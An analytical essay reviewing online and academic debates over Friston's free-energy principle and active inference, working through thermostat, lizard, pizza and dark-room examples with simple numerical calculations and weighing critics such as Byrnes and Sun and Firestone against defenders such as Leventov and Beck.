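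If someone said that stars burn hydrogen as a consequence of Hamiltonian mechanics, he argues, everyone would recognise the claim as nonsense, because Hamiltonian mechanics applies to everything, and whether stars burn hydrogen depends on what stars are like. He reacts the same way to the claim that brains learn models as a consequence of the free-energy principle.

Sennesh had made a similar criticism with the same comparison in 2018, in the thread on Alexander's essay. He wrote that Friston was like someone who formulates Hamiltonian mechanics and announces that he has solved physics. One still has to write down a real physical system, which for a pendulum means supplying a formula for its energy. Without that formula, the general equations can't be used to work out how the pendulum moves. Ramstead and colleagues concede as much about their own subject, writing that the model "does most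 of the heavy lifting" when scientists study a particular system.

They still claim that the principle is more than convenient. They argue that it is mathematically equivalent to maximum entropy inference, in which a scientist picks the least committed probability distribution that fits what is already known. Since that is the best inference one can draw from given knowledge, they conclude that a model built on the free-energy principle is the optimal model. But if a scientist knows only that a body stays near 37 °C, with a standard deviation of half a degree, maximum entropy inference gives a bell curve. The curve fairly summarizes what the scientist knows, but it doesn't describe how shivering and sweating regulate the body's temperature.

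### Bacteria, brains and rocks

Byrnes thinks the free-energy principle is a bad starting point for understanding the brain because it applies equally to bacteria and people. He wants to understand things such as curiosity, creativity, borderline personality disorder, and the signals from the retrosplenial cortex to the superior colliculus, and he doesn't expect to learn much about any of them from bacteria.

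One commenter called this "concise but devastating". Another pointed out that the laws of physics also apply to bacteria and people, and nobody calls them a bad place to start. Byrnes admitted that he had taken "a bit of a cheap shot", but saw a difference. The laws of physics, together with the initial conditions, determine what happens next. Homeostasis determines very little, since a creature that maintains itself may or may not explore its surroundings or turn on the light in a dark room. A third commenter said that a principle is useful to the extent that it rules things out. Physics rules out teleportation and energy from nothing, for people as well as bacteria.

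Another commenter's comparison with evolution suggests that a principle can be nearly tautological and very general and still rule things out. The claim that natural selection operates wherever things copy themselves under pressure from their environment is hard to dispute, and it covers bacteria and brains alike. Yet it has consequences that are not obvious from the definition. Ronald Fisher used it to explain why so many species produce males and females in roughly equal numbers. Whichever sex is rarer has more offspring on average, so selection favours parents who produce it. The case for the free-energy principle would be much stronger if its defenders could point to a result like that.

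The complaint also appears in the academic literature. In *Making life & mind as clear as possible, but not clearer*, the neuroscientist Gomez-Marin warns that by trying to understand everything in principle "we may explain nothing in practice".

Leventov disagreed with Byrnes about what the toy organism shows. He accepted that the principle is a tautology but said it does imply that organisms learn about their environments, and that even rocks "learn". A rock lying in the shade reaches the temperature of the air, and Leventov counts the rock's temperature as an inference about the air's. Ramstead and colleagues similarly say that, on one reading of the principle, anything coupled to something else has a model of it in a "very trivial sense", because its state carries an estimate of the other thing's state.

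In that sense, the organism in the uniform environment also has a model of its surroundings, and Byrnes's test doesn't rule it out. But this defence weakens the claim. A neuroscientist who reads that the brain builds a model of the world expects the claim to be true of brains but not of gravel. Ramstead and colleagues are open about using the weak sense. They cite Friston's "as if" reading of inference against critics who accuse them of mistaking features of the scientist's model for features of what it describes. That reading protects them from the accusation, but it also makes it harder to derive from the principle anything that a brain does and a rock doesn't.

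Leventov told Byrnes that active inference adds two assumptions the principle lacks: that the agent has beliefs about the future, and that it chooses actions to minimise expected free energy given those beliefs. In his reply, he quotes a passage from a 2022 paper by Friston and others that goes, within one sentence, from an agent's beliefs about the present to its most likely path into the future. He finds that step unconvincing, so he says only that the principle inspired active inference. This concedes Byrnes's main point about the principle. It also improves the argument, because a theory with real assumptions can be wrong and so can be informative.

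### Is the aim to define an agent?

Jeff Beck, defending the research programme in the comments under Byrnes's post, thought the critics had mistaken its purpose. He said its proponents want a precise definition of a thing, and then of an agent, in terms compatible with physics. A definition is a tautology, so the charge of tautology doesn't trouble them. He admitted that the result was "physics inspired philosophy of mind", and that this sounded useless.

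His argument for doing it anyway comes from the history of mathematics. Mathematicians once thought it obvious that any property defines a set. Then Bertrand Russell considered the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, which is a member of itself if and only if it isn't. Mathematicians found this contradiction only because they had tried to make the idea of a set exact. Beck thinks the everyday idea of a belief could have a similar fault, and that nobody will know until someone has described formally how matter can have a belief.

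He does not think reinforcement learning provides the definition. It describes an agent by what it can sense and do, how it draws inferences, and what reward it seeks. But it does not specify where the agent ends, whether at the skull, the fingertips or the things arranged on the desk. It also does not separate beliefs from desires. A man who walks past a bakery may not be hungry, or may think it is closed, and his behaviour alone cannot show which. Methods that infer reward from behaviour therefore have to assume something about the agent's beliefs, typically that it reasons perfectly.

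Beck prefers to define a kind of agent only by the statistics of its boundary, or Markov blanket, meaning how often various observations and actions occur together. To remain that kind of agent, it has to stay close to those statistics. He admitted that this "doesn't quite work for very technical reasons", but thought the general idea was right.

Byrnes answered that definitions and algorithms are different subjects. If he understands a robot's algorithm well enough, he can work out what it will do and why, without needing to know whether it is "really" an agent. Even a perfect definition of belief would not tell anyone how the brain works or how to build an intelligent machine. He took the desk and the fingertips to show the opposite, that the boundary of an agent is arbitrary and so there is nothing there to define.

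He said he would be interested in a definition of an agent that was built on the free-energy principle and agreed with common sense, so that a person counts as an agent and a rock or a flame does not. He would then try to restate the definition without free energy. If that proved impossible or pointlessly convoluted, he would count it as the first good reason to talk about the principle. This is a fair challenge, and Beck, by his own account, had not met it.

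Byrnes's answer is weaker when nobody understands the algorithm. Leventov made this point about deep reinforcement learning and transformers, the networks behind today's language models. Engineers train these systems rather than design them in detail. Someone who can't predict a system's behavior from its algorithm may have to reason about its beliefs and goals, and then the meaning of those words matters.

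Beck also suggested a practical use. A machine told to end world hunger might do it by killing everyone. He proposed recording people's actions in some field and the outcomes, then training an agent to reproduce the distributions of both. The designers could then ask for slightly better outcomes while holding the distribution of actions fixed, which would rule out drastic actions. Byrnes doubted that anyone could collect the data. Most human actions are invisible, such as deciding what to think about, and a machine that invents something has to go beyond the record. Beck's proposal also doesn't depend much on the principle. Engineers who fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning commonly use a KL divergence to keep the new model close to the old one, which requires no theory of living things.

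### The thermostat quiz

The next dispute is about whether the principle is a convenient way to think. Byrnes describes a thermostat in which a metal coil moves with the temperature and switches on a heater when the room gets too cold. An engineer would call this feedback control. In what Byrnes calls the "galaxy-brain" way of thinking, the thermostat and heater "predict" that the room will stay at a constant temperature, and the heater makes the prediction come true. He then asks what happens if the coil is a bit sticky, if two thermostats share a heater through an AND gate or an OR gate, or if the heater can turn on only once an hour.

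He leaves the answers to the reader, but they are easy to work out with an example. Suppose the thermostat is set to 20 °C, and the room warms by 6 °C an hour with the heater on and cools by 2 °C an hour with it off. A perfect switch would click on and off rapidly and hold the room at 20 °C. A sticky one might turn on only at 19.5 °C and off only at 20.5 °C, so the room would repeatedly warm for ten minutes and then cool for thirty.

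Suppose two thermostats in the same room are set to 19 and 21. With an AND gate, the heater runs only when both switches are closed, so the room settles at 19. With an OR gate, one closed switch is enough, so the room settles at 21.

With the hourly limit, the heater still turns off when the room reaches 20, but the room then cools until the hour is up. The temperature ends up swinging between 18.5 and 20, with the heater on for fifteen minutes in each hour. The average is 19.25, so the limit makes the room too cold.

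To redo this as active inference, one needs a generative model. The simplest choice is a fixed prior preference for temperatures near 20 °C, shaped like a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 °C, and a sensor that reads the temperature, T, exactly. Leaving out a constant, free energy is then

F = (T − 20)² / 2

The thermostat lowers F by turning the heater on below 20 degrees and off above it, so the model reproduces the perfect switch. To reproduce the sticky coil, the modeller has to add a threshold. The slope of F is half a nat per degree at 19.5 and 20.5, so a switch that responds only to slopes at least that steep will behave like the sticky one. The modeller has to get the half-nat figure from the coil, because nothing about free energy implies it.

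Adding the two thermostats' free energies is the obvious way to combine a preference for 19 with a preference for 21, but it gives the wrong answer, because the sum is lowest at 20, which neither gate produces. To get 19 and 21, the modeller has to treat the thermostats as separate agents, count the gate as part of their environment, and trace what the wiring does, whereas the engineer only had to trace the wiring.

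The hourly limit causes a different problem. An agent that compared plans by expected free energy over the coming hour would allow for the heater being unavailable by letting the room overshoot to 20.75, so that the temperature swung evenly around 20. A real thermostat cannot look ahead, so anyone who takes the word "predict" literally will get this question wrong.

The active inference description would be useful if the room had two unreliable thermometers, because it would show how much weight to give each reading. But a thermostat's metal coil doesn't estimate anything, and control engineers already use Bayesian estimation to combine unreliable readings.

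The worked answers support Byrnes, but his other evidence is weaker. He bets that people who think in terms of feedback would find the quiz easy and that people who think in terms of active inference would struggle, but he does not report giving it to anyone. He also recalls designing a complicated control system at an earlier job, with several interacting loops, which worked in simulation as he had pictured. He hadn't heard of active inference then, and none of the engineers he worked with mentioned it as a useful way to think about control. Their success without the theory is weak evidence against its usefulness, because the engineers may not have heard of it either.

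Leventov first responded that control theory becomes a very incomplete tool when one moves from designed machines to messy human brains. A commenter with a background in neuroscience made a similar point, comparing reliance on homeostasis and feedback to pushing a car instead of driving it. The commenter said many neuroscientists had become interested in the principle because those concepts failed to explain complex, goal-directed behaviour.

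Byrnes replied that he was not trying to explain the whole brain with control theory. He wants to call one part of the brain a feedback controller if it is one, as he thinks the system that regulates body fat is, and another part a reinforcement learner if it is one. He sees no more need for a single theory of the brain than for a single theory of the shoulder joint and the kidney. A commenter objected that the shoulder and the kidney do have much in common, since both consist of cells that translate DNA into proteins. The same commenter thought true unifying theories were so valuable that people should be strict about false ones, and suspected that Friston's was false.

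Eventually Byrnes asked Leventov whether it would be unhelpful, or even incorrect, to describe an actual thermostat as an active inference system. Leventov said it would be unhelpful but not incorrect, like saying that a group is a semigroup. In algebra, a semigroup is a set with an operation that combines any two members into a third, where how a longer combination is grouped makes no difference. A group is a semigroup that also has a member that changes nothing and, for each member, another that undoes it. Calling a group a semigroup is therefore correct, but it leaves out most of what makes a group easy to work with. For example, if ab = ac in a group, then b = c, but this often fails in other semigroups.

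The analogy describes the drawback of the active inference view very well, and Leventov conceded Byrnes's point about the thermostat when he used the word "unhelpful". The analogy is also hard to reconcile with Leventov's claim that active inference adds real assumptions to the principle. Byrnes had asked for an example of something that keeps itself intact but is not an active inference agent, and he had expected the thermostat to qualify. If even a coil and a heater have beliefs about the future and act to minimise expected free energy, those assumptions exclude very little. If the assumptions do exclude something, the hourly limit suggests that the thermostat should be among the first things excluded, because it takes no account of the coming hour.

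### A lizard with a known algorithm

Because feedback control is such a simple case, Byrnes repeated the argument with reinforcement learning. A cold-blooded lizard moves to warm spots when it is cold and to cool spots when it is hot. Byrnes asks the reader to suppose that its brain runs a reinforcement learning algorithm that rewards it for doing so. One can describe the lizard that way, or say that it "predicts" a constant body temperature and acts to make the prediction come true. Byrnes thinks the second description adds only confusion.

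Leventov replied that nobody was entitled to impose one algorithm or the other on a lizard, and that scientists should find out which better predicts its behaviour. That would be right for a real lizard, but Byrnes had stipulated which algorithm his lizard used. He told Leventov to imagine looking inside its head and finding every step of PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard method that improves an agent's behaviour by small, limited changes. One group of neurons would calculate a KL divergence, and another would adjust a setting whenever the divergence grew too large. Real lizards don't work like this, but one could. Someone who said that this lizard runs PPO would understand how it works much better than someone who said that it predicts a constant temperature.

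Leventov said he had skipped over the stipulation and agreed that the account in terms of the algorithm was more precise. In June 2026 Byrnes rewrote the example to prevent the misreading. The lizard's brain now literally runs PPO, and its reward is the negative of the squared difference between its internal temperature and a set point.

The new version makes the translation into active inference almost perfect. Taking the logarithm of a bell curve gives a squared penalty, as in the formula for the thermostat. The lizard's reward is therefore a prior preference in different notation, and the lizard favours exactly the same temperatures under both descriptions. The descriptions differ in how the lizard finds those temperatures. PPO learns which movements lead to reward and does not build a map. If a keeper moves the heat lamp overnight, a lizard that relies on PPO may well go to the old spot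 and have to relearn by trial and error. One that plans with a generative model could work out a new route as soon as it noticed where the lamp was. A zookeeper or a neuroscientist would want to know which kind of lizard it was, and they couldn't work that out from the statement that it minimises free energy.

Leventov still argued for a vocabulary that fits any architecture, with concepts such as agency or willingness to accept correction. "Reward" has a definite meaning in reinforcement learning, but he thinks it does not carry over to language models, which he also regards as agents. Byrnes's lizard example does not address this claim, since it concerns a single animal whose algorithm is known. To support the claim, Leventov would need to show that the common vocabulary helped someone answer a question about several kinds of system.

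### Two meanings of "predict"

The thermostat and lizard examples rest on a complaint about language. Byrnes compares the thermostat with a weather-forecasting supercomputer, which produces a signal now that its designers have optimised to match a different signal later. In the 2026 revision he added that a real predictor achieves the match by correcting its model when the two signals differ, not by cheating. A forecaster who predicted 20 °C and then heated the thermometer would be cheating, and a thermostat works only in this way, by changing the temperature to match its setting.

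Byrnes calls the forecast an explicit prediction and the thermostat's prediction implicit. He thinks writers influenced by Friston either barely mention the difference or ignore it. He finds it odd that people who talk constantly about prediction end up undervaluing it. The human cortex can build detailed predictive models, store them, and consult them to plan. A thermostat can't, and describing both as prediction makes the cortex's ability easy to overlook.

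Leventov objected that Byrnes had not defined his terms, though Byrnes had explained what he meant by an explicit prediction. Leventov suspected the distinction was an old one in philosophy, between the view that a mind contains representations of the world and the view that cognition is an organism's activity within it. He cited several papers on the subject by Friston's circle, but said he barely understood this literature and had no opinion on it.

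Those papers may well draw the distinction, and if so, the literature as a whole is more careful than Byrnes allows. But he is complaining about what happens when writers don't keep to it, as in the hourly heater example. A writer can say that a thermostat "predicts" 20 °C, meaning only that it acts as if it did, and then draw conclusions that hold only for a system that forecasts.

### Would it rule out any goals?

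Alexander had wondered whether the principle would disprove the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an intelligent mind can have almost any goal. Perhaps, he suggested, no mind could work unless its goal was to reduce free energy. Even a paperclip maximiser, the standard example of an intelligent machine with a worthless goal, might have to start by minimising uncertainty and have the goal of making paperclips added later as a hack.

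If the principle applies to whatever persists, it cannot have this consequence, because it covers both a machine that fills the world with paperclips and one that gets rid of every paperclip, as long as they keep themselves intact. Sennesh's explanation in the same thread implies the same for active inference. He wrote that any bounded utility function can be turned into a probability distribution, and so into a free energy, and that this was "a mathematical tautology". A paperclip maximiser can therefore be built without a hack, by giving it prior preferences that put nearly all their weight on observing a great many paperclips, which makes the goal part of the formula from the start.

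The drive to gain information doesn't change this. Suppose the agent's preferences put a probability of 0.999999 on seeing paperclips and 0.000001 on seeing none. The difference is worth 13.8 nats, while answering a yes-or-no question is worth at most 0.69 nats. Such an agent would investigate the world mainly where that helped it make paperclips, as one would expect of any competent paperclip maximiser.

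## Wanting and expecting: the pizza, the dark room and wishful thinking

In active inference, an agent's goals and its forecasts are both probability distributions over what it will observe. Supporters often go further and describe wanting something as a way of predicting it. Critics have tested that claim mainly against ordinary experience, where people can hope for something without expecting it, or expect something they dread. Their examples are imaginary, but readers can check most of them against their own lives.

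### Reaching for the pizza

Schwarz imagines wanting a slice of pizza. On the simplest account of active inference, his brain assigns a high probability to his eating one, while his senses indicate that he isn't. As with Kulveit's cup of tea, he can lower his free energy either by dropping the prediction or by grabbing a slice. Schwarz called this account of action "clearly nuts". Someone who reaches for pizza does so because he knows he isn't eating it and wants to be. Alexander brought the objection to many more readers by quoting it at length.

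Schwarz argues that some part of the mind other than perception must be choosing what to predict. If the predictions were just glitches in perception, it would be a miraculous coincidence that they are mostly about pleasant and useful things. But the part that chooses them then contains the desires that the theory was meant to do without.

He also objects that to get the pizza, he has to know where his arm and the pizza are and what lies between them. If his brain represents the pizza as already in his mouth, it's hard to see how he could pick it up from the plate.

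One of Alexander's readers replied that the prediction is always about the next moment. The person thinks "I am about to eat", which doesn't conflict with what he sees now. Somebody asked what happens if the pizza is in the fridge or at the supermarket. The first reader compared this to a bet in which a man is handed a green ball and asked which box it will be under in ten seconds. The man will name whichever box he chooses to put it under. In the same way, the reader said, someone who has decided to eat pizza expects to get off the couch and drive to the store.

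The bet is a good example, but it supports Schwarz. The man expects the ball to be under a certain box because he has decided to put it there. As someone objected in the same exchange, his decision is enough to explain what he does, without the expectation.

Schwarz suspected that Friston had something better in mind, and he tried to reconstruct it with two distributions. Q represents what the agent believes about the present. For a goal A, such as holding the slice, Q^A represents what the agent would believe if it learned that A was true, including that its arm was outstretched and its fingers felt the crust. The agent then picks the action that brings Q closest to Q^A. It no longer has to deceive itself, because its beliefs are separate from its target.

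He found this version much more plausible and much less revolutionary. It still has to explain why the agent has goal A, presumably because reaching leads to eating, which the agent desires. Perception and action also no longer minimise the same quantity, but solve two problems that happen to have similar mathematics. Expected free energy separates predicted from preferred observations, so the planning version of the theory avoids the practical objection, but where the preferences come from remains unexplained.

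Schwarz reads Friston as answering that organisms aim for states typical of their kind. That works for body temperature, but typical and desirable states often differ. Many insects have thousands of offspring, almost all of which die early. If two in a thousand survive, dying young has a surprise of 0.002 nats and surviving has a surprise of 6.2 nats, yet young insects don't try to die. Animals also go to great lengths to mate, though mating is often very rare. Schwarz sees no reason for evolution to make organisms seek common states rather than states that promote fitness.

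Kulveit's view that evolution fixes a few preferences directly avoids this problem. But those preferences then don't follow from the fact that living things stay in typical states, the starting point of the free-energy principle.

### The dark room

If people act to minimise surprise, they ought to find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing in it would surprise them. *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference* (Baltieri and Buckley, 2019) defines the dark room as the state an agent would occupy if it only minimised the sum of its prediction errors. Rationalist writers did not invent this objection. Friston reports in *Reinforcement learning or active inference* that friends and colleagues invariably raise it when they first hear his conclusion.

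He answers there that in one sense they are right, and that they have given a nice description of going to bed. But a person who stays in the room eventually becomes dehydrated or runs short of blood sugar, and those states are surprising.

A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that this would imply people want to rest in bed as much as possible and get up grudgingly to stay alive, which isn't how most people live. Someone else thought it sounded a lot like depression, but added that the behavior of people who aren't depressed needs explaining too. The objection is a good one because it concerns how people spend their time, not just whether they ever leave the room. If eating, drinking and washing take three hours a day, Friston's answer accounts for only those three hours. One of Alexander's readers knew people who pay to float in a dark, silent tank, but they do it for only an hour.

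In *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), the psychologists Sun and Firestone raise a further difficulty from the philosopher Klein. Hunger is easy to predict. A person lying with his eyes shut could correctly predict that he will get hungrier and hungrier and then die, so he would have no prediction error to correct by getting up.

Friston's side replies that the critics have misunderstood what surprise means. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes how unpredictable an agent's states are in themselves from how surprising they are under the agent's own generative model. That model includes prior beliefs, some of them inherited, such as an aversion to dehydration. Most agents would therefore find being shut in a dark room very surprising, however uniform the darkness. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has since restated the objection, and an essay with the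 same title as the 2022 textbook, *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, gives the same answer, that what counts as surprising depends on the species and the individual.

This corrects a mistake, but it isn't enough if the agent can learn. Suppose a woman's model gives a probability of one in a thousand to spending any waking hour in a dark room, and that this estimate carries as much weight as a thousand hours of experience. Her first hour there has a surprise of 6.9 nats. After a thousand more hours, the probability has risen to about a half and the surprise has fallen to 0.7. After a year of such hours the surprise is about 0.1, and she has no reason left to leave.

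One of Alexander's readers asked whether someone raised in a dark room from birth would look for anything else. Another said no, and added that according to Plato such a person would kill anyone who came to tell him about the world outside. But to explain why people do want to leave after a year in a dark room, the theory needs predictions that a year of evidence doesn't change.

### Predictions that evidence cannot change

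Sennesh thought the body supplied them. Drawing on the work of an adviser who studies emotion, he described the brain's main job as regulating the internal organs before anything goes wrong, using targets that evolution sets and experience can revise only slightly. A person in a dark room sees and hears nothing surprising, but surprising signals soon come from the organs, and the person has to go and deal with them. He warned that the physiological details might be crude or simply wrong.

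This answers Klein's point about hunger. The person may forecast his hunger perfectly, but he acts because of the gap between the state of his body and a target that his forecasts don't alter. But this target looks very much like an ordinary goal. Sennesh himself said that one could interpret these predictions as a form of reinforcement signal.

Most people would leave the dark room even if it had food, water and a heater to meet their bodily needs. Sennesh's account could explain this too, because he added that young and healthy people like states of high arousal, while older or less healthy people prefer quiet ones. The account therefore predicts that young and healthy people would leave first. But they would leave because they like excitement, and a psychologist could say so without mentioning surprise.

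Friston has also answered more directly that people don't expect to occupy dark rooms, so finding themselves in one is surprising. Sun and Firestone quote this answer and agree that an agent with such a prediction would leave, but they worry that the same reasoning explains everything. By that reasoning, people dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds.

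Sun and Firestone compare this with a dispute of the 1950s. The psychologist B. F. Skinner wanted to explain all behaviour by reinforcement, and the linguist Noam Chomsky pointed to things people do without any reward, such as talking to themselves or imitating the sound of a car. Skinner answered that people reinforce themselves. Chomsky replied that "reinforcement" then explained nothing, since it would fit whatever anyone did. Sun and Firestone think self-prediction has the same problem, because either people don't really predict how long they will linger in rooms, or they do so only in a sense that fits any behaviour.

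They also doubt that the necessary predictions could be unrevisable. For example, "I drink water when I'm thirsty" is false of people who learn that the water is unsafe, and of people on a religious fast or a hunger strike. The prediction could include these exceptions, but nobody is born knowing about fast days, so the exceptions would have to be learned, which would make the prediction revisable. Byrnes had noticed a similar problem in a book by the neuropsychologist Mark Solms, and complained that writers in this field sometimes fail to distinguish evolutionary learning from learning within an individual's lifetime. Leventov replied that good work on evolutionary learning under the free-energy principle had begun to appear only in 2022.

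Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark replied to Sun and Firestone in the same journal with *Controlled Optimism*, which argues that a working agent has to be optimistic. Sun and Firestone's *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* summarises the idea by saying that agents tend to predict full bellies and stable blood sugar, and act to make these predictions come true when they fail. Whether an agent acts or gives up the prediction depends on precision, which is its confidence in each prediction. For a hunger striker, the expectation of keeping to the strike has temporarily gained more precision than the expectation of being fed.

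If errors are normally distributed, each prediction adds half its precision times its squared error to free energy. Suppose a hunger striker's hunger is an error of 2 units with a precision of 1, and eating would be an error of 1 unit, with a precision of 6, against his expectation of keeping to the strike. Staying hungry adds 2 nats and eating adds 3, so he holds out. Once the hunger error reaches 3 units, staying hungry adds 4.5 nats, so he eats. This result is sensible, and one would do the same calculation for two competing desires of different strengths, with "precision" as the name for strength.

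In their letter, Van de Cruys and colleagues do say where precision comes from. Some bodily predictions are precise from birth, habits gain precision through repetition, and children pick up confident expectations from parents and peers. Experiments could show these claims about learning to be wrong, so the theory isn't trivial once someone has filled them in. But they also write that everything else must follow once one specifies an organism's body, niche and initial expectations. Those initial expectations contain much of what Sun and Firestone wanted explained.

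Klein, commenting on the exchange, said a theory should do more than fit behaviour well. Two theories of grammar, for example, may fit the same sentences even though only one describes how speakers produce them. He thought predictive processing still lacked a satisfying account of how motivation works within the brain's tight limits on space, speed and energy.

### Turning on the light

Friston gave a different answer in the interview that Alexander read. He said that the first thing anyone does on entering a dark room is turn on the light, because doing so resolves uncertainty. *Curious Inferences* (Seth, Millidge and colleagues, 2020), a letter to the journal, likewise argues that an agent which minimises expected free energy will take curious actions that lead it out of dark rooms.

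The formula for expected free energy supports this. Suppose a room has four equally likely layouts, and an agent can either sit in the dark and see nothing or turn on the light and see the layout. If it has no preference among the five possible views, preference fit contributes 1.61 nats to both plans. Turning on the light also brings an information gain of ln 4, or 1.39 nats, which lowers that plan's score to 0.22, so the agent turns on the light. Once it has looked around, it has nothing more to learn from the room, and it will go outside if its model includes anything to find out there.

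This is the best of the answers. It applies to the stocked room as well as the bare one, and the agent needs no special prediction about staying in the dark. But it depends on the information term, whose derivation is disputed, and on the agent's preferences being fairly even. An agent with a preference of 0.9 for darkness and 0.025 for each of the lit views stays in the dark, because sitting still has the lower score, 0.11 against 2.30 for turning on the light.

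Supporters don't always distinguish the two parts of the formula. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* says expected free energy offers an elegant solution to the dark room problem, but its reason is that humans, unlike bats, don't expect to spend long periods in dark rooms. This is the earlier answer about prior preferences, which doesn't involve curiosity.

Seth and colleagues describe expected free energy as prediction error "in the long term". This description brings back the dark-room problem, because an agent that stays in a sealed room forever makes no errors, whereas an explorer makes many and can at best learn to predict as well. One of Alexander's readers objected that something frightening would eventually break down the door. Another replied that a thought experiment may stipulate that nothing is outside, just as physics problems stipulate massless ropes.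 Even if something is outside, worrying about it would explain why people keep watch but not why they go dancing.

Alexander noticed writers shifting between accuracy and low surprise, and wanted someone to say which was meant. The formula includes both. Information gain rewards learning, preference fit rewards unsurprising outcomes, and the two can favour different actions. His complaint about the writing was right, and the phrase "long-term prediction error" is an example of the problem.

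People also enjoy some surprises for reasons other than learning. Sun and Firestone mention rollercoasters. Byrnes mentions stage magic, which delights audiences by confusing them, even though they usually don't find out how the trick works.

Sennesh had a second answer of his own, which doesn't rely on bodily goals. People model the lasting causes of their sensations, such as a sandwich, rather than the photons that bounce off it. Someone in a dark room has cut himself off from most of these causes. If his model also allows for causes he hasn't met yet, he can never be certain that he has found them all. To reduce his uncertainty, he would have to explore and control as much of the world as possible.

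A commenter replied that this agent now minimises an expected error over a region of the world in its model, rather than the prediction error of its senses. Both quantities make sense, and people seem to care about each at different times. They drink diet soda, which fools the tongue, but they also pay extra for a genuine Rembrandt. Sennesh answered that he had only wanted to show how radically the result changes with one's modelling assumptions. He was right, since an agent that minimises prediction error can go into the dark room or across the whole world, depending on those assumptions.

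### Acting on optimistic beliefs

In the same thread, Christiano distinguished two procedures that people might describe as minimising prediction error. In the first, which he called algorithm A, the agent translates its preferences into optimistic beliefs, adjusts its other beliefs to fit, including those about its own actions, and then does what it believes it will do. A man who wants tea assumes that he will soon be drinking some, infers that he must be about to put the kettle on, and puts it on. Christiano considered this equivalent to forming beliefs in the ordinary way and then acting to get what one wants, with the optimistic beliefs being an implementation detail.

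Algorithm B is a family of procedures in which the agent plans ahead to reduce its future prediction errors. This agent might read a textbook to predict the world better, or it might lock itself in a dark room. Christiano thought B was much harder to implement and had all kinds of strange implications, and he couldn't easily see how to turn it into something that wasn't obviously wrong.

If experiments showed that people raise an arm by predicting how a raised arm would feel, that would support algorithm A, in which people use predictions to carry out what they want. It would not show that people choose their careers, or their rooms, so as to be surprised less often, because a planner with ordinary desires could use the same mechanism to move his arm. Evidence for B would have to show people giving up things they want for the sake of predictability, beyond what their dislike of risk would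 explain.

Christiano guessed that Friston meant algorithm B, in which behaviour follows from the attempt to minimise long-term prediction error. The letter by Van de Cruys and colleagues describes behaviour this way, but it also describes planning as assuming success and inferring the behaviour that led to it, which is algorithm A. Expected free energy lies between the two, since the agent compares plans by looking ahead, as in B, but scores them partly by fixed preferences, as in A. The dark room is a serious problem for B without such preferences, but not for A, because under A a person who wants company will optimistically believe that he is about to have some.

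### Wanting without expecting

In 2024, Byrnes added a complaint to *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* that people can want something without expecting it, or expect it without wanting it. He called this obvious common sense, thought it deeply incompatible with the foundation of active inference, and wrote that he had not yet seen anyone address it in a way that made sense to him.

One of Alexander's readers had already made this complaint in 2018, asking why wanting something should make anyone predict it and pointing out that people expect pain without liking it. In their article, Sun and Firestone discuss what they call the collapse of belief and desire. In the traditional explanation, a man drinks water because he wants to quench his thirst and believes that water will do it, and neither the desire nor the belief would be enough alone. Predictive processing replaces both with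 a single prediction that he is drinking.

The mathematics of planning can represent Byrnes's examples because it uses separate distributions for what an agent predicts and what it prefers. A patient on the way to the dentist may give pain a predicted probability of 0.9 and a preferred probability of 0.05. The risk term is then 2.4 nats, but she goes anyway if she thinks an untreated tooth would be worse. Someone who buys a lottery ticket has the opposite pattern, with a tiny predicted probability of winning and a large preferred one. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* also treats agents with and without preferences as separate cases. Without preferences, free energy is lowest when the agent's beliefs fit the world, and adding preferences makes the minimum depend on value as well.

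So the complaint is wrong about the equations, but it is right about much of what supporters say about them. Van de Cruys and colleagues write that there is "no essential difference" between desires and beliefs. Leventov told Byrnes that goals are just beliefs about the future, and said that the thermostat "predicts", or "has preference for", a certain distribution of temperatures, as if the two meant the same thing. Described this way, the dentist's patient seems to be making two contradictory predictions about pain, when one of them is actually a preference.

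Van de Cruys and colleagues try to deal with the contradiction. Philosophers say that beliefs and desires have different directions of fit: a belief should change to match the world, while a desire is a reason to change the world. They treat this difference as a matter of degree that shifts with confidence. Their example is a child who sees herself as brilliant at mathematics. When she finds she isn't very good at it, she revises the expectation, and something like a goal turns into something like a belief.

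Some children do give up in this way. Others learn and fully accept that they are bad at mathematics but still want to be good at it, so they ask for help. Their state of mind is hard to describe with a theory that has one sliding scale, because their belief and desire are both strong and opposed.

### Two kinds of learning

Byrnes's seventh complaint is about how the brain learns. Supporters of active inference often say that changing one's predictions to match the world and changing the world to match one's predictions are two ways of doing the same thing. Byrnes grants that one can write a single equation for both, but argues that they can't be a single algorithm because the information available for learning is different in each case.

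When a prediction fails, the outcome shows what the correct prediction would have been. Someone who expected a ball to bounce sees where it stayed on the floor, and can correct every detail of the forecast at once. Engineers call learning from such corrections supervised learning, or self-supervised learning when the correct answers come from the data themselves. Choosing actions is a reinforcement learning problem, because the outcome of an action doesn't show what the right action would have been. A driver who takes the motorway and arrives late learns how long the motorway took, but not how long the other road would have taken or what he ought to have done.

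Many reinforcement learning systems contain a part that does learn from errors. In an actor-critic system, the critic predicts how much reward is coming and corrects itself when the reward arrives, while the actor chooses what to do. Byrnes accepts that the critic does something like supervised learning, but the actor still can't learn that way. He also thinks that in the human brain the critic is centred on the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, while the predictive model of the world is centred on the cortex, so he would treat even the critic and the world model as separate.

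Leventov noticed that Byrnes calls the algorithms "at least partly" different in his heading but says in the text that they can't be the same. Leventov accepted that brains and machines almost always implement them separately. But because they belong to one system, he thought one should also study what emerges when they are coupled. He compared them with a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces images and a second learns to distinguish them from real ones. An engineer who looked at each network separately would miss how each makes the other improve.

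Leventov added an argument from the neuroscientist Anil Seth's book *Being You* that perception would have no point without action. In Seth's account, creatures perceive the world in whatever way helps them act in it, and every action changes what they perceive next. Leventov concluded that one cannot consider learning predictions in complete isolation from choosing actions.

This is true, and Byrnes doesn't deny it. He told Leventov that if a system has seven connected components, one should describe all seven and how they work together. But two components can serve one purpose and still work differently, as a car's engine and brakes do. Leventov's argument shows why scientists should study perception and action together, but it doesn't show that they learn in the same way.

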